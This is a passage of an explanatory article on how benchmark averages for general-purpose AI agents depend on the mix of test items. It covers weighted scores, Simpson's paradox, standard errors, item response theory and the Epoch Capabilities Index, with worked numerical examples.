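# Can one benchmark score measure a general-purpose AI agent when the test items change?

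## How an average score depends on the mix of test items

A benchmark is a collection of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each separately scored task is an item, such as a multiple-choice question or a bug to fix in a code repository. Developers usually report an aggregate score, one number that summarises the results on many items. Most often this is the average, the percentage of items the system solved.

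An agent that writes good code but handles spreadsheets badly will get a high average on a test made up mostly of programming and a low one on a test made up mostly of office work, and both scores are accurate. This causes little trouble for software with a single job, because a test can imitate that job. A general-purpose agent does whatever computer work its user gives it, so there is no single job to imitate. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate test items by the abilities they require, object to averages over an arbitrary set of items because averaging this way relies on test conditions matching the conditions of use, and for general-purpose systems they no longer do.

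### The table behind the score

Every aggregate score comes from a response matrix, a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and a result in each cell. The result is 1 for success, 0 for failure or a fraction for partial credit, and the cell is empty if nobody ran that system on that item. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), a Stanford textbook, builds its statistical methods on this table. The book's second chapter, *Data* (Stanford AIMS Lab), has a table of 134 systems and 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents resolve reported issues in real software projects.

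Each of those 134 rows describes an agent rather than a language model alone. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, prompts, memory and retries. The same model can solve more items in a better scaffold.

Suppose an agent solves 430 of 500 items. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, separates two conclusions a reader might draw. The first is that the agent would solve about 86% of further items from the same source, an estimate that a larger test makes more precise. The second is that the agent has some general quality, such as coding ability, that will carry over to other formats and to real use. Adding items from the same source can't show whether the second conclusion is true. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality its makers say it measures (accounts differ on what this requires), and predictive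 validity is how well a score forecasts results on tasks outside the test.

One of the two inferences can hold when the other fails. Truong and Koyejo imagine a coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change from run to run, but the leading models are the ones whose training data included the site. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the test items. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example that a tester can directly measure accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, but can assess the abstraction "mathematical reasoning" only indirectly, through varied problem sets and expert judgement.

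### The score as a weighted average

Sort the items into categories and number them *k* = 1, 2, and so on. Let $w_k$ be the share of items in category *k*, and $a_k$ the agent's success rate there. The average score is then

$$S = \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Regrouping the average this way requires no assumption about how agents work. It separates the weights $w_k$, which the test's designers choose, from the success rates $a_k$, which depend on the agent and on the difficulty of the particular items in each category.

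Take two agents and two categories. Agent A solves 80% of coding items and 40% of office items. Agent B solves 60% of each.

| Share of coding items | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68 | 60 | A leads by 8 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 30% | 52 | 60 | B leads by 8 |

Both agents are the same in every row. A buyer with mostly coding work should prefer A, and one with mostly office work should prefer B. A leaderboard's ranking will suit the buyer whose work is closer to the mix of test items its designers chose.

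An overall score need not weight categories by their number of items. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) averages the category averages, giving each category equal weight however many tests it contains. Beam's developers used this score to compare versions of their model and as a target to raise during development, so the choice of weights also helped shape the model. Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how the tests are divided into categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one capability scale to the average scores of many benchmarks, acknowledges a related weakness in its method, which is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight even though the questions and answers stay the same.

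### When a new mix can reverse an order

If both agents face the same mix, A's lead over B is the weighted sum of its leads in the separate categories:

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_k w_k\,(a_k^A - a_k^B).$$

No choice of weights can put B ahead when A is better in every category, because every term is at least zero. If B is better in even one category, some mix favours B, though it may have to be a test made up entirely of that category. Whether a *plausible* mix favours B has to be checked with data, and the answer varies a good deal.

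Some rankings change little when the mix of test items changes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared five coding agents and found OpenAI's Codex ahead in most task categories, so Codex could lose first place only under a mix concentrated on the other categories. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a test of models that simulate scenes of hands at work, gives six categories equal weight and also reports what happens when each weight varies between 1/12 and 1/4. The gap between two models' average scores is linear in the weights, so its extremes lie at the corners of the permitted region, and checking twenty corners was enough to test every pair. The order held throughout for 47 of the 55 pairs, and the top model always stayed first, though several places in the middle of the table could change.

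*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, checked how its ranking responds to different grading weights on a fixed set of tasks. The ranking looks even more stable here. Tripling the weight of one grading category at a time only swapped third and fourth place. This is reassuring about the grading scheme, but a buyer can infer little from it about how other tasks would change the ranking.

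*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) comes closer to replacing the items. It labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, then scored 15 open-weight models on test sets sampled in four ways, with 100 sets of 1,000 questions for each. A model's accuracy moved by an average of 3.4 percentage points across the four mixes in English and 5.0 in Korean. Shifts this small matter little when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but they can reorder close competitors. The order of 29.5% of model pairs changed between science questions and questions on art and sports, and a different model came first on a test set built for a legal chatbot than on a generic one. These were language models of an earlier generation, mostly answering questions, so the figures themselves may not carry over to current agents.

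### Simpson's paradox

So far both agents have faced the same items. If they face different items, one agent can score higher than the other in every category and still have the lower average.

Agent C solves 70% of coding items and 30% of office items, ten points below A in both. If A's workload is 20% coding and C's is 90% coding, A scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 and C scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66. The weaker agent leads by 18 points because its workload was easier.

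Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains it through the same weighted averages, where a reversal can happen only if the two overall rates use different weights. Even with different weights, it cannot happen if one agent's rate in its worst category is higher than the other's rate in its best, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest rates being averaged.

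In records of real work, agents often have different mixes of tasks because users decide which agent gets which job. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's, so their overall acceptance rates are based on different mixes of work. Documentation's share of Claude Code's requests also fell by 23 percentage points between the early and late parts of the record. A shift like this could raise or lower an agent's acceptance rate even if the agent stayed the same.

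A fuller reversal appears in a larger set of pull requests from the same five agents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, compared requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, with requests that credited none. Here the two ways of working are the competitors and the agents are the categories. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the co-authored requests and 79.8% of the others, which makes human help look harmful. But within four of the five agents, they merged co-authored requests more often, by 41 percentage points for Copilot and 34 for Devin, though the differences for the other two of the four were too small to distinguish from zero. The overall rates reversed because Codex, which had a high merge rate and almost never credited a co-author, supplied about 94% of the requests without one.

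The gaps for individual agents also partly reflected the mix of requests. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same repository, Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. When they also excluded requests with only one saved change, Copilot's gap fell to 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant, although few requests remained for that comparison. Each new way of sorting the items revealed another difference in mix. The formula holds for any set of categories, so it can't be used to choose among them.

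Benchmarks have the same problem whenever some models lack results on some items. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows over time, has results for 72 models on up to 1,055 problems, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab, the older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880. A simple average of each model's results would therefore compare old and new models on different problems. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) addresses the same problem in scores that combine benchmarks, where missing benchmark results change the weights each model receives.

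### How far a new mix can move a score

Write $w'_k$ for the weights of a new mix and suppose the success rates stay put. The score changes by $\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,a_k$. Both sets of weights sum to one, so subtracting the same constant from every $a_k$ leaves this sum unchanged. Choose the midpoint between the agent's best and worst category rates. No rate then lies further from zero than half the range, and it follows that

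$$|S' - S| \;\le\; \underbrace{\tfrac12 \sum_k |w'_k - w_k|}_{\text{distance between mixes}} \times \underbrace{\left(\max_k a_k - \min_k a_k\right)}_{\text{range of success rates}}.$$

The distance here is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the share of the test that would have to move from one category to another to turn the old mix into the new one. Wu (2015), in lecture notes on probability, gives both the half-sum formula and the corresponding limit on how much two averages can differ.

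Reducing coding from 70% to 30% of the test shifts 0.4 of the weight to other items. Agent A's success rates span 40 points across item types, so this shift can change its score by at most 0.4 × 40 = 16 points, which is exactly the fall from 68 to 52. Agent B has the same success rate on every item type, so reweighting doesn't change its score.

With more than two categories, the bound is often loose. Suppose A also solves 60% of research items, and a fifth of the test moves from coding to research. The bound is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, but the score drops by only 4 because the weight moved from A's best category to a middle one, not to its worst.

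The same argument applies to one agent's lead over another. A is 20 points ahead of B in coding and 20 behind in office work, so the range of their differences is 40. An 8-point lead therefore cannot disappear unless at least a fifth (8/40) of the test moves from one category to another. Moving exactly a fifth from coding to office work produces the tie at 50%. Anyone with category results for two agents can do this calculation before trusting their ranking.

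### Three kinds of shift

All of this assumes that the categories and the success rates stay fixed while the proportions change. Items can change in other ways.

When a new test has the same categories in a different mix, the formula gives the new score from the category results and the new weights. If the new weights are only roughly known, the bound limits the error in that score.

When items within a category get harder or easier, the success rates change but the weights don't. If new coding items cut A's rate from 80% to 60%, its score on the 70% coding test falls from 68 to 54, even though the mix is the same and the bound on the score change is therefore zero. The formula still gives the new score, but only after someone has measured the new rate. If the old test had both easy and hard coding items, measuring a separate rate for each turns the problem back into a change of mix. This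 doesn't help when the new items are harder than anything in the old test.

Deployment work unlike anything in the test had a weight of zero, and the agent's success rate on it is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a quarter of A's future work is of this kind and the rest matches the test that is 70% coding, A's overall success rate could be anywhere from 51% to 76%.

Such gaps are common. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched items from 43 agent benchmarks to a map of US occupations. Computer and mathematical work dominated the items, though it accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the items and legal work 0.3%, though they estimate that 88% and 70% of the work in those fields is digital. Over 40% of the branches on their map, some of them physical work, had no items. One could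 still put a score for management or law into the formula, but it would rest on a small and probably unrepresentative set of tasks.

Researchers respond to this dependence on the mix of items in four ways. Some keep the plain average and treat it as a result on a stated set of items. Others estimate one underlying ability with item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the system's ability and the item's properties. A third group publishes a capability profile, with separate results for several abilities, and lets users weight them according to the work they want to assign. A fourth group rejects the single number because they doubt that it reflects any one quality.

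## The case for the plain average

Defenders of the plain average claim only that an agent will do about as well on further items from the same source. This forecast doesn't require a statistical model or a definition of intelligence. Anyone with the table of each agent's result on each item can recompute the average and see which items contributed to it. Adding a new agent doesn't change the older scores. It can change ratings built from head-to-head comparisons, so Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, freezes each model's rating on its office-work test when the model enters the company's index.

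Buyers can also put an expected success rate straight into a calculation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, considered an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. Write $M$ for the model's time, $R$ for the review, $H$ for the expert's own working time and $w$ for the model's success rate. Then

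$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)\,H.$$

Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5 took under five minutes and succeeded 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed its work and redid the failed tasks, the average time would fall to about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have needed an extra hour. A model has to succeed about 28% of the time to break even. The calculation multiplies an average failure rate by an average task length, but the models failed more often on long tasks, so it underestimates the time spent redoing work. Weighting each task by its hours corrects this and still produces an average.

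### Observed scores and true scores

The theory behind this use of averages dates from the early twentieth century. Classical test theory splits an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and an error $e$:

$$X = T + e.$$

The error has a mean of zero and no correlation with the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that evaluators who average results over items adopt this theory, usually without stating it.

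The true score is the average an agent would get over endless repetitions of the test, with new items drawn from the same distribution each time. It exists for any agent and any item distribution, even if the agent has no single underlying ability, which is the theory's main attraction for someone defending the average. The theory's weak point is its error term. Jo and Wilson argue that rewording a prompt can shift an AI system's results systematically, and adding items won't average such a shift away.

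How far an observed score is likely to fall from the true one depends on the number of items. For $n$ independently drawn items with results of 0 or 1, and an observed success rate $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An agent that solves 430 of 500 items scores $p = 0.86$, with a standard error of 1.55 percentage points. A 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 83% to 89%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

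Items often come in related groups, such as several questions about one document or several bugs from one code repository. An agent that misreads the document may miss every question on it, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If each group has $m$ items and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, statisticians divide the number of items by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which they call the design effect. Suppose the 500 items form 50 groups of ten, with $\rho = 0.3$. The design effect is 3.7, so the test is worth about 135 independent items. The standard error rises to 3.0 points and the interval widens to 80–92%. When groups differ in size, one can add up the deviations from the average within each group *g* before squaring them:

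$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (x_i - \bar{x})\Big)^2}.$$

Correcting for repeated gradings of the same task can raise the standard error considerably. To score each model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at each task and had three experts grade every attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of cases. The standard error would be 1.1 points if the gradings were independent and 3.4 points if all nine gradings of each task agreed. The right figure for those 220 tasks is probably between the two, because experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. It would be higher if a model's results on tasks from the same occupation were correlated.

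Comparing two agents is easier than measuring either one if both take the same items, because an unlucky draw of hard items lowers both scores. Suppose the first agent solves 430 of 500 items and a rival solves 415 of the same 500, with 30 items solved only by the first agent and 15 only by the rival. The standard error of the 3-point difference is 1.3 points. If each agent took a separate random set of 500 items, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and a 3-point lead could easily be luck.

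### Moving an average to a new workload

A buyer can keep the category success rates $a_k$ and use new weights $w'_k$ that match the buyer's own work. Artificial Analysis does this for whole professions, with weights that reflect how often each capability appears in the work. Its test of workflows in business software counts for 35% of its strategy and operations index but 5% of its legal index.

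Reweighting costs some precision. If category *k* has $n_k$ items, the standard error of the new score is

$$\text{SE}' = \sqrt{\sum_k (w'_k)^2\,\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}},$$

so a category with a large weight and few items dominates it. Agent A, the strong coder of the earlier example, scored 52% on a mix with 70% office items. If the rates behind that forecast came from 350 coding items and 150 office items, its standard error is 2.9 points. If they came from 490 and 10, the standard error is almost 11. With no office items at all there would be no forecast to make, and even broad tests have such gaps. GDPval leaves out manual labour, along with tasks that involve proprietary software, private personal data or communication between people.

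A forecast can also fail when every category is present but the work inside one has changed. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, dropping help such as where to find data in the attached files. The underlying tasks stayed the same, but GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The published rates would therefore be too optimistic for a buyer whose staff write short, vague requests, however carefully the occupations were matched. The professional indexes at Artificial Analysis raise a similar doubt, because the same 91 tasks in four business scenarios represent managing legal matters in the legal index and pharmacy workflows in the medical one.

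### When the total is supposed to say everything

Some readers treat an average as a full summary of the agent, not just a forecast, so they consider two agents with the same total equally capable. Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* if the rest of the data adds no information about the quantity of interest. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, set out what follows if the total score is sufficient for an agent's ability.

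Their argument also assumes local independence, meaning that once an agent's ability is fixed, success on one item doesn't change its chance of success on another. Consider two possible records with the same total. In one the agent solves item *j* and misses item *k*, in the other it does the reverse, and everything else is identical. If the total is sufficient, the relative probability of these records can't depend on who took the test. With $p_j$ for the chance of solving item *j*, this means

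$$\frac{p_j/(1-p_j)}{p_k/(1-p_k)} = r_{jk},$$

where $r_{jk}$ is the same for every agent. The odds of solving *j* are a fixed multiple of the odds of solving *k*. Applying this to every pair of items leaves a single number $\theta$ for each agent, its ability, and a single number $z_j$ for each item, its difficulty:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z_j)}}.$$

This is the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory.

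Agents with uneven skills violate the condition. Agent A solves 80% of coding items and 40% of office items, so its odds are 4 and 2/3, a ratio of 6. Agent B solves 60% of both, so its ratio is 1. If each agent solves exactly one of the two items, Agent A is six times as likely to have solved the coding item as the office item, while Agent B is equally likely to have solved either. Which item an agent solved is therefore evidence about the agent that the total omits.

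The result is conditional, so it doesn't establish that AI agents have only one ability. An average can forecast success on a workload if the test items are a representative sample of it, but treating the total as a complete summary assumes the Rasch model. Under that model, the abler agent has the better chance on every item, so changing the mix of items can't reverse the expected order. Reversals too large to be sampling error are evidence against treating the total as a complete summary, but not against using the average to forecast.

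Truong and colleagues used the model to find flawed test items. If the model holds, systems that solve one item should tend to solve the others, so an item that correlates negatively with the rest may be flawed. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. In GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, one item's grading program accepted 7 as the answer but rejected 7.00. An earlier clean-up of that benchmark had moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second. A plain average gives flawed items the same weight as sound ones. However, the method can also flag sound items, because items that require very different skills can correlate negatively.

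### Choosing a workload for a general-purpose agent

The main objection to the average is that it needs a particular workload, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. Its defenders could reply by taking the weights from the economy. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within them, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. But GDP and wages determine only which occupations are included. Each occupation has the same number of tasks in the public set, so audio technicians count as much as lawyers. Success rates varied widely between occupations, so weighting them by wages could noticeably change the total.

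*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes GDPval as still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in the reports that accompany new models, but inadequate for testing those models because OpenAI designed it before agents were common. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October 2026, it dropped its own version of GDPval. It still reports results separately in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, as Elo ratings computed from comparisons between models' work. The top three models are rated 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of about 26 points, so the test does not separate them. A buyer also cannot tell from an Elo rating what share of a workload a model can do, and an average was attractive because it showed this.

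Kan and colleagues also think it is a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that can profit from the strongest models, so their rival benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Their objection concerns which workload to average over. Either choice is defensible, because a forecaster of AI revenue and a labour economist need different weights. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) instead broadens the occupational approach by adding 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, though it does not weight them by GDP either.

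These choices affect the rankings. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets others download it) was 3 points in the old Artificial Analysis index and is 12 in the new one. The best such model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still unreleased at the time. It is level with the leaders on GDPval-AA, so dropping that test may explain part of the wider gap, but Artificial Analysis also replaced several other tests or made them harder in the same update. Six models rank first on at least one of the new index's nine tests.

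Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a more radical answer in 2007, which was to average over every computable environment and weight each one by its simplicity. They called the result universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so testers would have to approximate it.

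The length of a program also depends on the language or, in the formal version, on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, but because the weights are powers of two, a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, one can build a reference machine with a very short program for an environment that gives full reward while the agent follows that policy and nothing once it departs from it. That environment can take nearly all the weight, so even a foolish policy can score close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective. There is no agreed definition of a "natural" machine to use instead, and it is hard to see why short programs should resemble the work people want done.

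Giving every possible task equal weight can't replace choosing which tasks matter, because every agent would then get the same average on inputs it hasn't seen. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and extended to search with William Macready in 1997. Suppose a task is to label ten inputs 0 or 1, and an agent has seen the correct labels for eight. Four possible tasks fit those labels, one for each way of labelling the last two inputs. Across those four tasks, each remaining input is labelled 1 twice and 0 twice, so any guess is right half the time, and a careful learner gets the same average on the unseen inputs as a coin-flipper.

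That rules out equal weights over all logically possible tasks, nearly all of which have no pattern to learn, but not equal weights over a chosen list. The Artificial Analysis index gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. These weights describe one possible workload, and the index's scores are meaningful to a reader who accepts it. Occupational weights have the advantage that a critic can check them against labour statistics, but they only justify an average for a particular economy at a particular time, not for the agent in general.

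### When systems have taken different items

Even an agreed workload is not enough if the systems took different parts of the test. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this case by giving each system a known ability and each item a known difficulty, generating results and then removing some of them. Kang measured how well the averages recovered the true order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

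In a simulation based on an older language benchmark, with complete results, the correlation was 1.00. In another, based on security products, a third of the results were missing and the items ranged widely in difficulty. The correlation fell to 0.81, and a product that had faced mostly sophisticated attacks dropped from second place to fifth. Kang then varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty over 150 combinations. The lowest correlation was 0.24, with 70% of results missing. When results were missing at random instead of according to difficulty, the lowest was 0.77. An IRT model that estimates difficulty and discrimination along with ability averaged at least 0.993 in every combination.

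An example in Kang's analysis shows how averages can mislead when systems take items of different difficulty. One system has an ability of 2 and takes items of difficulty 1, while another has an ability of −0.5 and takes items of difficulty −1.5. Both succeed about 73% of the time, because with equal discrimination the success rate depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty.

Kang generated the data from the same kind of IRT model that performed so well, and acknowledges that this design favours it. Real agents may have no single ability for such a model to estimate. Assuming a single ability also favours the average when results are complete. If one ability drives success on every item, the stronger system has the higher expected score on any shared set, and only chance can reverse their order. The average's failure with missing results is more certain, because unequal items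 can distort it whatever the agents are like. A tester can fix this without IRT, by running the missing combinations or by comparing systems only on the items they share. That becomes difficult when a developer has withdrawn an old system, or when two systems have few items in common. IRT also needs some overlap, and Kang's simulations guaranteed at least two items for each system and three systems for each item.

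## The case for estimating one underlying ability

Since nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask a general-purpose agent to do, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, propose measuring constructs, which are unobserved qualities that affect success on many tasks. They would test directly whether an AI system can drive a car, but would measure its spatial reasoning to find out whether it can navigate an unfamiliar place, recognise a rotated shape and draw plans for an engine. They expect such a measurement to hold for tasks nobody has thought of yet. Their evidence that constructs can forecast outcomes comes from people, such as studies in which cognitive ability predicts academic grades, and they warn that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in an AI system. Their proposal allows for many constructs,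 but one of the scoring methods they recommend is item response theory (IRT), and the simplest IRT models assume just one ability.

### From one parameter to three

The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. In the Rasch model, an agent of ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $z_j$ with probability $\sigma(\theta - z_j)$. This probability is 50% when the difficulty equals the ability, 73% when it is one unit lower, 88% when it is two units lower and 27% when it is one unit higher. Statisticians also call this the one-parameter model because it describes each item by a single number, its difficulty.

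Some items separate strong agents from weak ones better than others do. An item with an unreliable grader, for instance, passes some weak agents and fails some strong ones. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination $a_j$ as well:

$$p_j = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta - z_j)\big).$$

An agent one unit above an item's difficulty now has a 62% chance of solving it if the item's discrimination is 0.5, and an 88% chance if it is 2. Under the Rasch model, the number of items solved completely summarized an agent's results. That summary is now a weighted total, in which each solved item counts in proportion to its discrimination. As long as every discrimination is positive, the more able agent still has the better chance on every item.

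The three-parameter model allows for guessing. If $c_j$ is the chance that an agent with no relevant ability gets the item right, then

$$p_j = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta - z_j)\big).$$

On a multiple-choice question with four options, $c_j$ is about 0.25, so an agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Guessing matters less for agent tasks, because an agent is unlikely to fix a software bug or build a correct spreadsheet by luck.

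### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

Testers know neither the abilities nor the difficulties at the start. They have only the response matrix, so a program estimates both at once. It searches for the values that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the results that actually occurred:

$$L = \prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,x_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{1-x_{ij}}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if agent *i* solved item *j* and 0 if it failed, and the product skips empty cells. Under the one-parameter model, the likelihood is highest when the expected number of successes equals the actual number for every agent and every item. A program can start with all values at zero, raise the ability estimates of agents that solved more items than expected, raise the difficulty estimates of items that fewer agents solved than expected, and repeat until the expected and actual totals match.

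Because the product skips empty cells, IRT can compare systems that took different tests. Suppose one system solves 73% of a large set of items, X, and 50% of another set, Y. A second system never took X, but solves 73% of Y and 50% of a third set, Z. If we set the difficulty of X to 0, the first system has an ability of 1 and Y has a difficulty of 1. The second system then has an ability of 2, and Z has a difficulty of 2. For the missing cells, the model predicts that the first system would solve 27% of Z and the second would solve 88% of X.

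The items in Y connect the two tests. Items that test makers keep from one version to the next for this purpose are called anchor items. If the tests had no items or systems in common, the model would fit the data equally well with one whole test shifted up or down the scale.

Even with a good connection, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps between them unchanged. Once the model includes discriminations, the size of a unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination gives the same predictions. If an agent solves every item, the likelihood keeps rising as its ability goes to infinity, so programs usually add a penalty for extreme values or a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible.

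### Correcting for harder items

On a test that mixes items of difficulty 0 with items of difficulty 2, an agent of ability 1 has a 73% chance of passing each easier item and a 27% chance of passing each harder one.

| Mix of items | Expected average | Ability implied |
|---|---|---|
| 80% difficulty 0, 20% difficulty 2 | 64% | 1 |
| 20% difficulty 0, 80% difficulty 2 | 36% | 1 |

Someone who saw only the averages might think the agent had become much worse. To recover its ability from 64 successes on the first test of 100 items, one solves

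$$80\,\sigma(\theta) + 20\,\sigma(\theta - 2) = 64,$$

and gets $\theta \approx 1$. For the second test, the equation is $20\,\sigma(\theta) + 80\,\sigma(\theta-2) = 36$, and the answer is again about 1.

This works only if the testers know how difficult each item is. If they replace every item, they have to estimate the new difficulties from systems that took both tests or from anchor items. With IRT, testers account for harder items when they link the two tests, rather than in the agent's score. This is easier because they can use results from any system that took both tests.

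### How much information an item gives

Some items reveal more about an agent's ability than others. For one item under the one-parameter model, the logarithm of the likelihood is $x \log p + (1-x)\log(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to ability works out to $x - p$, the result minus the expected result. The variance of that slope is the Fisher information:

$$I(\theta) = p(1-p).$$

An item gives the most information, 0.25, when the agent has a 50% chance of solving it. The information falls to 0.20 at 73% or 27% and to 0.01 at 99%, so 25 items at 99% give about as much as one at 50%. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. In the example, both mixes of 100 items give a standard error of 0.23. With 100 items of difficulty −4, which the same agent solves 99.3% of the time, the standard error would be about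 1.2, and the test could barely distinguish the agent from one of ability 0 or 2. A saturated test, on which the leading systems all score near the top, has this problem.

The quantity $p(1-p)$ also appears in the standard error of a plain average, but there a larger value means less precision. An average is least certain at a 50% success rate, because each result could easily go either way. But the success rate also changes fastest with ability at 50%, and this outweighs the added noise when estimating ability.

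Information is proportional to the square of an item's discrimination, $a_j^2$, so an item with twice the discrimination gives four times as much information at the same success rate. Guessing reduces the information because some correct answers are luck. When an item's difficulty equals the agent's ability, a 25% guessing rate lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15.

### Why a change of subject is different

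Agent A from the earlier examples solves 80% of coding items and 40% of office items, and Agent B solves 60% of both. Suppose both kinds of item were equally hard for the systems that testers used to set the scale, so that every item has a difficulty of 0. Agent B's estimated ability is then 0.41 on any mix. Agent A's is 1.39 when estimated from the coding items alone and −0.41 from the office items alone. Agent A leads with an estimate of 0.75 on a test with 70% coding items but trails with 0.08 on a test with 30%, so the ranking reverses as it did with the averages.

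The model cannot account for this by rating the office items as harder, because it gives each item one difficulty for all agents, and these items are harder for A but not for B. In the previous example, the model could predict from a single number how a change in difficulty affected every agent. Moving from coding to office work changes which agent has the advantage, which a model with one ability cannot represent. The case for a single scale depends heavily on how often real agents differ in this way, which is an empirical question.

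### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general scale of this kind comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its researchers developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. They wanted to follow progress over many years, but single benchmarks saturate within months or years. Two weak models both score 0% on a very hard mathematics test even if one is far better, and two strong models both get nearly full marks on an easy test of common sense.

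Their model resembles the two-parameter model, but with whole benchmarks where IRT has items:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b* and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope depends on how widely a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. Suppose one benchmark has all its items at difficulty 1, and another has half at 0 and half at 2. A model of capability 1 averages 50% on both, but a model of capability 2 averages 73% on the first and 69% on the second. Spreading out the difficulties flattens the curve, here to a slope of about 0.8. A benchmark with a flatter curve separates similar models less sharply but stays useful over a wider range of capability.

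The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and came from Epoch AI's own tests and outside sources. After leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, the researchers had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table. They fitted the statistical model by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The fitting takes a few seconds. The difficulty estimates were least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most models scored close to zero on them, and the researchers suspect that these estimates are too high.

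They had to make two arbitrary choices to fix the scale. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relabels the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

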